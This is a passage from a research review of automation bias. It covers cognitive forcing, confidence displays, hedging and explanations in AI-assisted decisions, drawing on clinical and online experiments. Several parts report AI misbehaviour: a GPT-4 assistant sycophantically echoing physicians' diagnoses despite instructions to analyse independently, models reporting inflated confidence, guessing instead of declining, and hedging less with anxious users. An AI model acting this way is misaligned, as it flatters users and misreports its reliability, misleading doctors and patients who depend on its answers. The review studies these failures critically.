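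Recording an answer first only partly protects people from automation bias. The physicians who used CORA all committed to an answer before seeing CORA's, but they still gave up 17 of the 48 correct answers that it contradicted. A comparison group would be needed to tell whether they would have given up more without that step.

### Three ways to delay the answer

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, made such a comparison before generative assistants were in wide use. They borrowed the idea of cognitive forcing from medicine, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" interrupt doctors who are about to settle on a diagnosis too quickly. In their experiment, 199 people recruited online looked at pictures of meals. For each meal, they had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates from a list of about ten, then choose a low-carbohydrate substitute with a similar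 flavour. A simulated AI suggested a swap and gave reasons for it. On a quarter of the meals, it misidentified the main source of carbohydrates and suggested replacing a different ingredient.

Some participants saw the suggestion immediately, with or without a statement of the system's confidence. Others used one of three forcing designs. The first made them choose before seeing the suggestion, then let them change their answer. The second showed the suggestion only if they clicked a button, and the third made them wait 30 seconds for it. Participants also worked on some of the meals under a second condition, which for some was no AI at all.

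| Choice of ingredient to replace | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI, when it was wrong | No advice | 64% | 48% |

Wrong suggestions greatly reduced accuracy when people saw them immediately, and forcing recovered a little under half of the loss. But overall accuracy was the same with and without forcing, so the forced group must have done worse when the advice was right. The averages imply that people chose correctly on about 72% of the meals with right advice when they saw it immediately, and on about 67% with forcing. This five-point loss is a rough estimate from rounded figures and could be due to chance. If it is real, forcing raises overall accuracy only when a tool is wrong in more than about 21% of cases. Forcing could still be worthwhile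 with a more accurate tool if following wrong advice does more harm than rejecting right advice.

Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences among the three designs, so their experiment does not show that committing to an answer is what helped. A pause or an extra click may work as well as a recorded answer, or one design may be better but the groups, of only about 44 people each, were too small to reveal it.

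### Do people dislike being made to think?

Participants' ratings give only modest support to the claim the experiment is often cited for, that people dislike the designs that protect them best. In Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, Buçinca recalls that participants disliked the interventions. On a five-point scale, they rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 versus 2.64), but they found the task no more difficult, and the differences in trust and in wanting to use the system frequently could have been due to chance.

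The rest of the evidence is correlational. People who trusted and liked the system less did better when it was wrong. This may be because effective designs are unpleasant, or because people who noticed the system's mistakes then trusted and liked it less.

Buçinca and colleagues also examined "need for cognition", a trait that reflects how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. They concluded that forcing mainly helped people who scored high on it, and *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* cites that result as a reason to adapt support to the individual. But the difference between high and low scorers depends on which decision is counted. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of people who picked the right ingredient to replace by nearly the same amount in both groups, from 8% to 29% among high scorers and from 9% to 26% among low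 scorers. A gap appeared only when the substitute also had to be right, with high scorers improving from 2% to 11% and low scorers from 3% to 6%.

High scorers also liked forcing less than other participants did. Professionals may tolerate it more readily than consumers, as a commentator in Communications of the ACM expects, because their mistakes have more serious consequences. The food experiment can't test that because only a small bonus depended on the answers.

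### Biased advice about psychiatric emergencies

*Out with AI, in with the psychiatrist*, a study of decision support in depression care, noted that nobody had explored how forcing affects psychiatric decisions. Vejandla and colleagues (2026) tested three forcing methods with 373 participants, who judged the risk of violence in psychiatric cases with biased AI recommendations. Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Watchdog* that none of the methods reduced the influence of the bias, and that they were especially ineffective among people with a low need for cognition.

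The type of error may explain the difference from the food experiment. Someone who stops to think about a meal can see the bread that the system overlooked. But a recommendation that exaggerates the danger posed by members of one group may look reasonable in any single case. The bias becomes visible only when someone compares many cases, so thinking harder about one patient does not reveal it.

Changing the form of the advice worked better in a related experiment. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts decided whether to send medical help or the police to someone in a mental health crisis. Without AI advice, their decisions showed no bias. When a biased system recommended what to do, both groups chose the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. When the system only flagged a feature of the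 case, their decisions remained unbiased. Like a forcing design, a flag leaves the person with a judgement to make, but it doesn't add a step. The two experiments differed in other ways, so they don't prove that flags are better than forcing.

### Should the doctor or the model go first?

Earlier research gave some reason to have people decide before they see the tool's answer. Buçinca and colleagues cite a study by Green and Chen (2019) in which people made better decisions when they saw an algorithm's recommendation after deciding on their own. In medical imaging, Fogliato and colleagues (2022) found an anchoring effect when radiologists saw AI output before assessing the image. But anchoring on a correct answer is helpful, so weakening the tool's influence is better only if it mostly blocks bad advice.

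Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, compared consulting a language model before and after making one's own diagnosis. Seventy US physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, worked through up to six written cases in an hour. For each case they listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, chose a final diagnosis and proposed up to three next steps. They used a version of GPT-4 instructed to analyse the case itself, compare its analysis with the physician's and criticise both.

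In the AI-first group, 27 physicians gave the model the case and read its analysis before answering. In the AI-second group, 43 physicians first answered using conventional resources such as PubMed and Google. They then pasted the case and their answers into the model, and kept or revised their answers. Two graders scored the answers without knowing which group they came from.

| Condition | Average score |
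|---|---|
| Conventional resources only | 75% |
| AI second | 82% |
| AI first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

Using AI first and using it second both gave better results than conventional resources. AI first scored three points higher than AI second, but this difference could be due to chance (95% confidence interval from 1.7 points in favour of AI second to 7.6 points in favour of AI first). The trial was large enough to detect a difference of about 10 points, so a smaller advantage either way remains possible.

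The AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16) on the final diagnosis and next steps, which Everett and colleagues call clinically actionable decisions. This was one of several secondary comparisons, so it needs repeating, but these decisions are the part of the answer that would most affect a patient.

The 75% is the average of the AI-second physicians' own first answers, not the score of a separate group, so some of their seven-point gain may reflect a second look at the case. There is no sign that these physicians put less effort into their first answers because they knew AI help was coming, which would have defeated much of the purpose of asking for them. Their average was close to the 74% median for physicians with only conventional resources in Goh and colleagues' earlier trial, which used the same cases and scoring.

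AI-second physicians still revised their first answers after seeing the model's analysis. Their scores on the actionable decisions rose in 52 of 146 cases and fell in 12. The declines show that recording an answer first did not always protect physicians from unhelpful advice, though 11 of the 12 were by a single point out of four.

These results provide little evidence about automation bias, because Everett and colleagues did not plant errors and the model scored higher alone than the physicians did with conventional resources. When the model is more accurate than the physicians, any procedure that makes them follow it more closely will tend to raise their scores. AI first might have done better on the actionable decisions for that reason, but following the model more closely would do harm on a case where it was wrong. A direct test would compare the two reading orders using planted errors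 like those in the trial by Qazi and colleagues.

### The model can anchor on the doctor

Making people decide first creates a new problem with generative assistants, because a language model that receives a doctor's opinion along with the case may adjust its answer to fit that opinion. Older detection software marks the same spots on a mammogram whatever the radiologist thinks.

Everett and colleagues had anticipated this and instructed the model to complete its own analysis before considering anything the physician had written. During the sessions, though, the facilitator noticed signs that it was not doing so, and the researchers checked a random sample of 58 encounters, half from each group. In the AI-second sample, the model's supposedly independent list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of encounters. As a baseline, the researchers compared the same physicians'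 diagnoses with lists the model had produced without seeing any physician's answer, and all three appeared in 3%. For next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%.

The sample covers only two of the six cases, and the researchers chose the analysis after seeing the transcripts. Still, the 48% represents 14 of 29 encounters, compared with one in the other group, a difference that is hard to attribute to chance. The model listed five diagnoses and criticised each one, so it did not necessarily endorse every diagnosis it repeated. Everett and colleagues connect the result with sycophancy, language models' tendency to agree with users, which earlier research has traced partly to training that rewards answers people like.

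Suppose a doctor's preferred diagnosis is right 70% of the time, and an independent model lists it in 90% of the cases where it is right and 20% of those where it is wrong. If the model lists the doctor's diagnosis, the chance that the diagnosis is right rises to 91%. If the model leaves it out, the chance falls to 23%, and the doctor has good reason to reconsider. A model that repeats whatever the doctor wrote would agree every time, so the chance would stay at 70% even though the doctor would feel more confident.

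This also suggests a second explanation for the better actionable decisions in the AI-first group. Those physicians may have followed good advice more closely, or the AI may have given them more ideas they had not already had. The trial cannot separate these explanations. The groups also differed in how they got the comparison of the two analyses. The AI-second group saw it automatically, except in the 10% of cases where the model omitted it, while the AI-first group could choose whether to open it.

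Software could keep the model from seeing the doctor's answer. The doctor would type it into a form that the model cannot read, the model would analyse the case in a separate conversation, and the software would show both answers once they were final. Everett and colleagues instead relied on an instruction inside a single conversation, which the model did not reliably follow. People using an ordinary chatbot can write their own answer elsewhere and ask an open question, since a prompt that begins "I think this is pneumonia" gives the model an answer to agree with.

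### Questions about an assistant's plan

Many assistants now show a plan before they carry out a long task, so users can check something shorter than the finished text. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested whether questions about the plan would help people find mistakes. In their online experiment, 214 people reviewed AI-written plans and drafts for five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews and tidying up council meeting minutes. Three of the plans contained a planted error: a wrong step, a missing step or several irrelevant steps. Each draft followed its plan, so it repeated any error.

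One group had to pick a step in the plan and identify an assumption behind it. Another had to choose the most important step and consider what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both exercises, and a control group only clicked "Proceed". Everyone then wrote feedback on the draft, and the researchers recorded whether the feedback identified the error.

People who looked for assumptions missed the fewest errors, and those who considered what might fail missed the most. That difference was statistically significant, but neither group differed significantly from the control group. The experiment therefore suggests that asking people to look for assumptions works better than asking them what might fail, but it doesn't show that either question works better than no question.

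A second statistical analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, conflicts with the simple averages. It associates the assumptions exercise with less accurate feedback than in the control group, the reverse of what the averages show. It also associates planted errors with higher accuracy, although on average people did worse on the tasks that contained them. This could be because the analysis counted inaccurate answers where the text refers to accurate ones. Until this is resolved, the experiment only weakly supports the claim by Ghosh and colleagues that the assumptions exercise reduces overreliance.

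People got all of these questions after they had read the draft and rated how ready it was, so nobody had formed an independent judgement before seeing the draft. The exercises could only prompt a second look, which sometimes helped in separate interviews with 12 people. One participant had skimmed a draft without knowing where to start checking it. When asked about assumptions, they went back to the plan and noticed that the AI seemed to assume access to information that the source did not contain.

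Requiring people to write something may add little to simply interrupting them. In an experiment by Poonsiriwong and colleagues, 150 people planned a trip and a work presentation with a chatbot that tried to steer some of their choices. People without any protection followed the steering 71.7% of the time, compared with 53.7% for those who saw a warning as the steering happened and 63.0% for those who also had to type a reply. The typed reply had no detectable benefit, but with only 30 people in each group, the results don't establish that it did harm either.

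### What counts as a first judgement when the task is to write?

A radiologist can record "recall" or "don't recall" in a second before seeing the tool's answer. Writing a full first version of a letter, report or program before consulting an assistant would take up most of the time the assistant was supposed to save. People using an assistant for these tasks therefore have to make a smaller judgement first, and it should cover the part where a mistake would matter most.

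A doctor replying to a patient could note how urgent the message is and the most likely cause before opening the draft. In the experiment by Biro and colleagues, a doctor who had already written "possible emergency" would have easily noticed the conflict with the draft about a stomach virus. The note would not have helped them catch the misspelled medicine in another draft, because doctors don't write down expected spellings in advance. A short first judgement should therefore help most with omissions and wrong conclusions. Finding invented or altered details still requires comparing the draft with its source.

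Kazemitabaar and colleagues tried a similar compromise in programming. According to Ghosh and colleagues, learners had to explain their reasoning step by step before they received AI-generated code, which kept them engaged and discouraged passive copying. A professional who wants to finish a program quickly, rather than learn to program, may not accept the same delay.

Reading the source first is a lighter requirement than deciding first, but many people don't do it unprompted. Seven of the 12 people Ghosh and colleagues interviewed turned to the source material only after the AI had produced its plan and draft, which had already suggested which points were important. *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024) describes an experiment on this problem. Participants did eight human-resources tasks with an AI system, whose responses contained planted, invented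 statements in half of the tasks. On half of the tasks, participants also had to complete a forcing step, called "Read-First", "Highlight" or "Formulate" depending on their group. The names suggest increasing amounts of work, from reading to marking relevant passages to composing something oneself. Only "Formulate" produces a judgement that a person could later compare with the AI's answer.

The assistant can also give part of an answer and leave the person to complete it. Poonsiriwong and colleagues summarise an experiment by de Jong and colleagues (2025) in which people were less likely to rely on incorrect answers when they saw partial solutions than when they saw no explanation, and even less likely when they saw complete solutions. Withholding part of the reasoning presumably makes people think more, but it also removes steps where they might have spotted the mistake.

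Some people have no first judgement to record. In the experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, many people asked about film details because they didn't remember them, and forcing them to guess would only have produced more wrong answers. A form that asks for a first answer should accept "I don't know", which also identifies the cases where the person has no judgement of their own to compare with the assistant's answer and needs an outside source.

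### The cost in time

In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians who decided before seeing the AI's answer spent an average of 688 seconds on each case, and those who used the AI first spent 631, a difference within chance. Six physicians in the decide-first group had not followed the procedure on every case. Without them, that group's average was 723 seconds, about a minute and a half longer than with AI first, a statistically significant difference. An extra 15% may be acceptable for a difficult diagnosis, but an extra minute and a half would more than double the time spent on a routine message that takes a minute to answer.

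As with checking, preventing each mistake takes more time as tools improve. If a first answer takes 90 seconds and saves 19 right answers for every 100 cases with wrong advice (the gain from forcing in the food experiment), then with a tool that is wrong on 2% of cases, each answer saved takes more than six and a half hours of extra work. This is only a rough illustration, because the 90 seconds and the 19 in 100 come from very different tasks.

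People may also stop taking their initial decision seriously. *Who Does What?*, an analysis of the roles that language models play in decisions, cites research in which forcing made automation bias worse, and mentions the alert fatigue that makes physicians dismiss warnings. A doctor who has to type a first diagnosis 40 times a day could start typing the first thing that comes to mind. The forcing experiments were all too short to show whether this happens, since the food task took about 15 minutes and the physicians' sessions an hour.

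Buçinca and colleagues suggest using cognitive forcing, such as requiring a first answer, only in the small share of cases where it is likely to improve the decision. A hospital could require a first answer for suspected emergencies and high-risk medicines, and let staff open routine drafts immediately. It is fairly easy to choose cases by how serious a mistake would be. Choosing them by how likely the assistant is to be wrong would save more time but requires a reliable estimate of the assistant's uncertainty.

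## Does it help to show how confident the tool is?

With a reliable estimate of a tool's uncertainty, people would know which of its answers to check. A confidence display is any signal of how likely an output is to be right, whether a number, a colour, or a phrase such as "I'm not sure". It can reduce automation bias only if wrong outputs tend to get lower confidence than right ones, and if people respond to low confidence by checking the output or using their own judgement. Pilots and students have often responded sensibly to confidence displays on older tools. Language models are a harder case because their confidence is difficult to estimate and a long answer has no single confidence level.

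### Calibrated and overconfident displays

Suppose a tool for reading wrist X-rays is right on 80 films out of 100. It gets 49 of the 50 adult films right but only 31 of the 50 children's films. The doctor is right on 35 films in each group. How she should best use the tool depends on the confidence it displays.

| Display | Adults' films | Children's films | Best choice if she believes the numbers | Right answers |
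|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated for each group | 98% | 62% | Follow the tool for adults, use her own answer for children | 84 |
| Overconfident | 99% | 90% | Always follow the tool | 80 |
| Same number on every film | 80% | 80% | Always follow the tool | 80 |

A display is well calibrated if outputs marked 62% are right 62% of the time. The display that shows 80% on every film is perfectly calibrated, since the tool is right on 80 films in 100, but it doesn't help the doctor decide which answers to reject. The overconfident display, though, ranks the films correctly, so if the doctor learned from experience that "90%" meant something closer to 60%, she could use it to get all 84.

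The gain also depends on how accurate the doctor is. If she were right on only 30 of the children's films, she would do best to follow the tool there too, so even a perfectly calibrated display would not help her.

### Pilots, radar images and incomes

In Sarter and Schroeder's icing experiment, *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, pilots did worse with wrong information from an aid than with no aid. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, then tested a confidence display with 30 instructor pilots, who each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator with a neural network that helped them detect and handle ice. Half knew only how reliable the aid was overall, while the other half saw its confidence updated continually. Pilots with the updated display had significantly fewer stalls caused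 by ice and estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working, which suggests that the display kept them open to evidence against the aid. But these pilots could tell from the aircraft whether their response was working, whereas someone who acts on a chatbot's answer may wait weeks for such feedback.

Students also adjusted their answers to the displayed confidence in *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors* (Spain and Bliss, 2009). Forty-one students saw simulated radar images for one second each and judged whether each contained a target. An aid displayed 75%, 50% or 25% confidence that a target was present, which matched the true share of images with targets. When the images were clear, students reported a target in about 77%, 52% and 34% of them, respectively.

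Spain and Bliss also saw a drawback. Students reported a target in 63% of the empty images when the aid was 75% confident, compared with 26% when it was 25% confident, which the researchers likened to automation bias. But people who know that three in four images contain a target should need less evidence to report one. Only six of the 24 images at 75% confidence were empty, so the average student raised about four false alarms there, compared with about five at 25% confidence. At both levels, students were right about 70% of the time and would have been right 75% of the time if they had always given the likelier answer, so they relied on the aid slightly too little.

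The aid's reputation also affected how students used the number. In poor images marked 75%, students reported a target 85% of the time when the researchers had described the aid as highly advanced, and 74% of the time when they had described it as obsolete.

People can respond correctly to a confidence display and still gain nothing from it. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) reports an experiment in which 72 people predicted from census data whether individuals earned more than $50,000 a year. For each of 40 cases, they gave their own answer and then chose between it and a model's. Half of them saw a well-calibrated confidence score, which showed how often the model was right on similar cases. This group switched to the model's answer more often when its confidence was above 80%, while the others switched about equally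 often at every confidence level.

Final accuracy was no better when people saw the model's confidence scores. People also found the model's low-confidence cases hard, and they were less accurate than the model at every confidence level (65% against 75% overall). When a low score led them to keep their own answer, that answer was, on average, worse than the model's. When the score was high, they usually agreed with the model already. With 36 people on each side of the comparison, Zhang and colleagues could have missed a small gain, but their explanation is convincing. A low score is most useful to someone who has information the tool lacks, or who can look up the answer.

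### Where does a language model's confidence come from?

A classifier like the one in the income experiment computes a probability for each category, while a language model computes probabilities for pieces of text. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) describes three main ways to estimate a language model's confidence in an answer.

The most direct way to measure a language model's confidence is to read the probabilities of the words it generates. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, did this for multiple-choice questions by rescaling the model's probabilities for the letters A to D to add up to one. For short-answer questions, they showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and used the probability of "true".

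Models often split a word into several pieces, so Villavicencio and colleagues calculated the uncertainty of a whole word as

uncertainty = 1 − exp(average of the logarithms of the pieces' probabilities)

If a word has two pieces with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, their geometric mean is √(0.9 × 0.4), or 0.6, so the word's uncertainty is 40%. This measures how predictable the word was, not whether the claim is true. In "the patient should take 20 mg", the word "should" could have a low probability because "must" would fit equally well. A wrong dose could have a high probability if it often appears in similar texts. Developers also can't always get these probabilities from the company that runs the model.

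Users can ask any chatbot how confident it is, but the confidence it reports tends to be too high. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites research from 2023 in which models reported an average confidence of 94%, whatever the quality of their explanations. Newer models may do better. Steyvers and colleagues cite evidence that self-reported confidence is less accurate than confidence read from the model's word probabilities.

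The third way is to ask the model the same question several times and measure how often its answers agree in meaning. This takes more computing, and if the model repeats the same mistake every time, as models often did in *Humanity's First Exam*, the method reports high confidence in a wrong answer.

### One answer, many claims

Even a perfect method could not give a long answer one meaningful score. Suppose an answer makes ten claims, each with a 95% chance of being right. The average confidence is 95%, but if the errors are independent, the chance that the whole answer is right is only about 60%. Another answer makes nine claims that are certainly right and one that has a 50% chance of being right. Its average is also 95%, and the chance that it is entirely right is 50%. Neither the average nor the overall chance shows that a reader would have to check every claim in the first answer but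 only one in the second.

Readers don't agree on the right unit either. In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 12 people to highlight anything doubtful in long AI-written texts. They marked single words, sentences and whole paragraphs, as well as relations between facts. One participant was puzzled that a text described something as observed in 1054 and then as first detected in 1968. A score on either sentence would not have revealed the apparent conflict. Participants who knew little about a subject often doubted the text in general but couldn't say which part was wrong.

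### Scores for answers, steps and words

Villavicencio and colleagues tested whether the level of detail in a confidence display affects how people use it. They recruited 192 people in the United States, nearly all with a degree and none with a medical job, to answer eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Everyone saw the same answers, which GPT-4o-mini had written in advance, and four of the eight were wrong. Participants could follow links in the answers or use a search panel.

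The researchers divided participants into four groups of 48. The first group saw no confidence information. The second saw a bar showing the model's self-reported uncertainty about the whole answer. The third saw a diagram of the main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with a self-reported percentage. The fourth saw uncertain words highlighted in red, based on word probabilities, and could adjust the threshold for highlighting.

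| | No display | Whole answer | Reasoning steps | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI when it was right | 83% | 77% | 82% | 89% |
| Agreed with the AI when it was wrong | 52% | 55% | 52% | 57% |
| Agreed with the AI overall | 67% | 66% | 67% | 73% |
| Gave the right final answer | 66% | 62% | 65% | 65% |
| Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) | 4.25 | 4.09 | 3.96 | 4.16 |

Highlighting words increased people's agreement with the AI by a statistically significant amount compared with the group that saw no display. A warning about uncertain words should have the opposite effect. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the marks reassured people about particular parts of an answer. Most words have no strong highlight, so readers may have taken the unmarked text as checked, much as images without marks reassured mammogram readers. The experiment did not test that explanation, and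 some participants dismissed the marks as "visual noise".

The extra agreement did not change overall accuracy because it was about as large for wrong answers as for right ones, and the AI was wrong half the time. If the AI were right on 90% of such questions, the same shift would raise accuracy by about five percentage points. Word highlighting seems to have made people more willing to follow the AI but no better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

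Showing participants scores for reasoning steps made them check outside sources less often. They clicked a link on 32% of questions and searched the web on 25%, compared with 56% and 34% in the group with no display. The researchers see a risk that people will treat the display as a substitute for independent evidence, and some of the written comments support this. One participant wrote that they did not check because the tool seemed to have summarised all the key information.

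The drop in searching may have been less harmful than it sounds. People with step scores searched on 34% of the questions the AI got wrong, the same as the average for people without a display, and on 16% of those it got right. They mostly cut searches they didn't need. They followed wrong answers no more often than the group with no display. The concern is stronger for links, which they opened less often in general.

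None of the displays significantly changed accuracy. The questions were hard enough that checking did not guarantee a right answer. One participant reported searching carefully and feeling very confident but got only half the questions right. The uncertainty estimates may also have been poor, and better ones might have helped. The researchers wanted to reproduce what current methods provide, so they did not select or recalibrate the estimates for quality. Such estimates are often overconfident when the answer is wrong.

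Each level of detail also had its own design and its own method of estimating uncertainty. The red words, for example, might have had a different effect if their colours had come from a better estimate. The experiment therefore compares three realistic displays but can't show that the level of detail caused the differences in their effects.

### When the highlighting falls on the mistakes

People can make good use of accurate highlighting. In a second car-shopping experiment by Spatharioti and colleagues, 120 people used a search tool built on GPT-3. Some saw measurements highlighted in red if the model had given the number a probability of 50% or less. Others saw the same red highlighting, plus green on the remaining measurements. On a task where the tool's first answer tended to be wrong, 26% of people without highlighting chose the right car, compared with 53% of those with only red highlighting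 and 58% of those with both colours.

People with highlighting did better mainly because they searched again. Among those who had asked for the full comparison in their first query, 15 of 31 with highlighting asked a meaningful follow-up question on the difficult task, compared with 2 of 19 without it. On the previous task, where the tool's answers were mostly right, only 5 of 24 people with highlighting did so. A good display should produce this kind of selective response.

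However, the researchers had made this easy by giving the model the correct measurements for everything except the first query of the difficult task. As a result, low-confidence marks fell mostly on real errors, and a second query usually returned the right number. With an ordinary assistant, asking again could produce the same mistake. The experiment is good evidence that people will act on an accurate signal when checking takes a few seconds, but it doesn't show that word probabilities provide such a signal.

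Later work has had mixed results. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) summarises research in which word-level marks reduced overreliance, but often slowed people down without reliably improving appropriate reliance. The paper's own experiment shows how people can notice a warning and not act on it. When 26 researchers edited AI-written text with a tool that marked unsupported claims, they trusted the model less than with ordinary source citations but did not edit its text significantly more.

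People may also need help deciding what to check first. Mei and colleagues built a system that ranks the doubtful parts of a long answer, explains why each is doubtful and suggests what to do. Eighteen people checked text with this system and with a plain confidence display, and could do only a limited amount of checking. With the ranking system, they verified more efficiently, divided their effort better and found the work less demanding than with the plain display. No one worked without confidence information, so the study doesn't show whether the plain display was better than nothing.

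### Does it help if the assistant says "I'm not sure"?

A tool can hedge in the wording of its answer, without a special display, and people respond strongly to hedges. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began with "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and 96% of the time when it began with "I am certain it's". But phrases with similar meanings had different effects. People relied on the answer 52% of the time after "I'm pretty sure it's" and 84% of the time after "I'm pretty confident it's". All of the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 judgements per phrase, so some of that gap may be chance. Even so, a developer could not safely assume that the two phrases convey the same level of confidence.

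*Examining the Impact of Large Language Models' Uncertainty Expression on User Reliance* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested hedges on complete answers. In the experiment, 404 people in four groups answered eight medical questions. Three of the groups saw answers from Microsoft's Copilot, which was wrong on half of the questions. One of these groups saw the answers without hedges. In the other two, half of the answers began with a hedge, worded either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") or impersonally ("There is uncertainty, but it seems..."). The fourth group had no AI and mostly searched the web.

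People who saw first-person hedges in the AI's answers were right 72.8% of the time, compared with 63.9% for those who saw answers without hedges and 74.2% for those who had no AI. Impersonal hedges had a smaller effect, which could be due to chance. The researchers placed the hedges at random, so hedged answers were no more likely to be wrong than others. The improvement therefore can't have come from people learning which answers to doubt.

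| | No AI | AI, no hedges | First-person group, unhedged answers | First-person group, hedged answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right when the AI was right | 77.9% | 88.5% | 92.2% | 89.2% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 64.7% | 33.0% | 43.6% | 52.0% |

The hedges seem to have worked partly as a general warning, since people in the first-person group also caught more errors in answers without a hedge. Within that group, adding a hedge to an answer lowered people's performance by 3.0 points when the AI was right and raised it by 8.4 when the AI was wrong. If those differences are real, randomly placed hedges help only when the assistant is wrong on more than about 26% of questions. For its hedges to help, a more accurate assistant would need to be more likely to hedge when it is wrong than when it is right.

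Even hedging only the wrong answers might not have helped much in this experiment. If people had still responded to each kind of answer as they did, they would have been right about 72% of the time, hardly better than the 71% for people without AI on the same measure. People would probably have paid more attention to hedges that proved reliable. But they did not learn whether their answers were right, so they would have had to check answers to discover that the hedges were reliable.

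First-person hedges also made people less willing to use the system, averaging 2.91 out of 5 compared with 3.25 without hedges. A company that wants people to keep using its assistant therefore has a reason to make it sound more certain than it should.

Steyvers and colleagues tested wording that did match the model's confidence. Across two sets of experiments, 301 people read language models' explanations of their answers and estimated the chance that each answer was right. With the models' usual wording, people overestimated the models' accuracy. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. The researchers then had the models write low-, medium- and high-confidence versions of their explanations. When the wording matched the confidence calculated from the models' probabilities, people's estimates were closer to the truth and they were better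 at telling right answers from wrong ones.

This shows that a model can contain useful information about its reliability that its usual wording does not convey. The overestimates were probably larger than they would be in everyday use, because the researchers chose questions from across the range of model confidence, and the models were right on only 50% to 63% of them. The researchers also mainly measured what people believed about an answer, not whether they checked it before acting.

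Evidence from real conversations is weaker. Biswas and Lin found that when an assistant expressed uncertainty, users who questioned the answer were slightly more likely to ask for support than to dispute it. But assistants may express uncertainty more often on questions that people would check anyway.

Models also don't hedge consistently. According to *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Ulmer and colleagues (2025) found that models favour decisive answers and use few hedges, and Jackson and colleagues (2025) found that models explained probabilities less often when a situation was more severe or the user sounded anxious. A missing warning could do the most harm in those cases. Another team used extra training to make models' hedges better match their confidence, so the problem may be partly fixable.

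### How often do current models guess?

Declining to answer is the simplest way for an assistant to signal low confidence, and leading models differ widely in how often they do it. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining when it cannot answer a factual question correctly. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reports a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, and *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) gives the firm's figures for three other models.

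The last column below shows what these rates mean for a user if each model can answer half of the questions and always answers those.

| Model | Guessed when it could not answer correctly | Share of its answers that would be right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | 67% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 90% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 96% |

On these assumptions, a user could learn a lot just from seeing that either Gemini model had answered, but much less from seeing that Astra or Opus had. Low guessing rates are therefore possible in leading models, though not yet standard. In reality, the models can answer different numbers of questions, and a model that declined every question would have a guessing rate of zero but be useless. Artificial Analysis also ran the models at different effort settings, and people mostly ask easier questions than the ones in its test.

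If the model in the film experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues had declined to answer instead of making up answers, participants would at least have had no wrong answers to copy.

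## Do explanations, sources and checking tools help?

Along with its answer, an assistant can give the user an explanation, a link to a source or a tool for checking its claims. This support can reduce automation bias only if it looks weaker when the answer is wrong than when it is right, and if examining it takes less effort than working out the answer without help.

In the wrist X-ray example, the tool is right on 80 films and wrong on 20. Suppose it also gives a reason for each answer, and the doctor finds the reason convincing for 72 of the right answers but only 4 of the wrong ones. Of the 76 answers that convince her, 95% are right. Only a third of the other 24 are right, so she is better off using her own judgement on those. But if the reasons convince her on 18 of the 20 wrong answers, then 72 of the 90 convincing answers are right, which is 80%, the same as for the tool's answers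 overall. The reasons would then make her more confident without helping her decide which answers to reject.

### Convincing reasons for wrong answers

Early studies seemed to show that explanations improved people's decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, pointed out that the AI in those studies was usually much more accurate than the people. In one study of fake reviews, people were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with the AI, while the AI alone was right 87%. Anything that made people follow that AI more often would have raised their scores, whether or not they understood its explanations.

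Bansal and colleagues chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from a US law school admission test. Everyone with AI help saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence. Some also saw an explanation, either highlighted text in the reviews or a short written argument for the logic questions.

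On the beer reviews, people working alone scored 82% and the AI alone scored 84%. People who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence scored 89%, and those who also saw the reasons for its recommendation scored 88%. In no task did any kind of explanation, including highlights chosen by a person, significantly raise scores above those of people who saw only the recommendation and confidence.

The average again combined opposite effects. On the beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's recommendation tended to raise accuracy when the AI was right and lower it when the AI was wrong. But on the book reviews, explanations raised accuracy by about 5% when the AI was wrong. Most people could spot the AI's mistakes about books unaided, and they learned after each review whether they had been right. Bansal and colleagues suggest that these participants saw some obvious mistakes and became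 more careful.

The explanations may have added little because people could already see how confident the AI was. The AI was wrong on eight of the 50 reviews in each set, and seven of those were among the 25 it was less confident about. The researchers also tried highlighting evidence for both answers on those 25 reviews. People then agreed with the AI less often, as intended, but they did not get significantly more reviews right. The AI was right on 18 of the 25, so disagreeing with it more often could easily introduce as many errors as it corrected.

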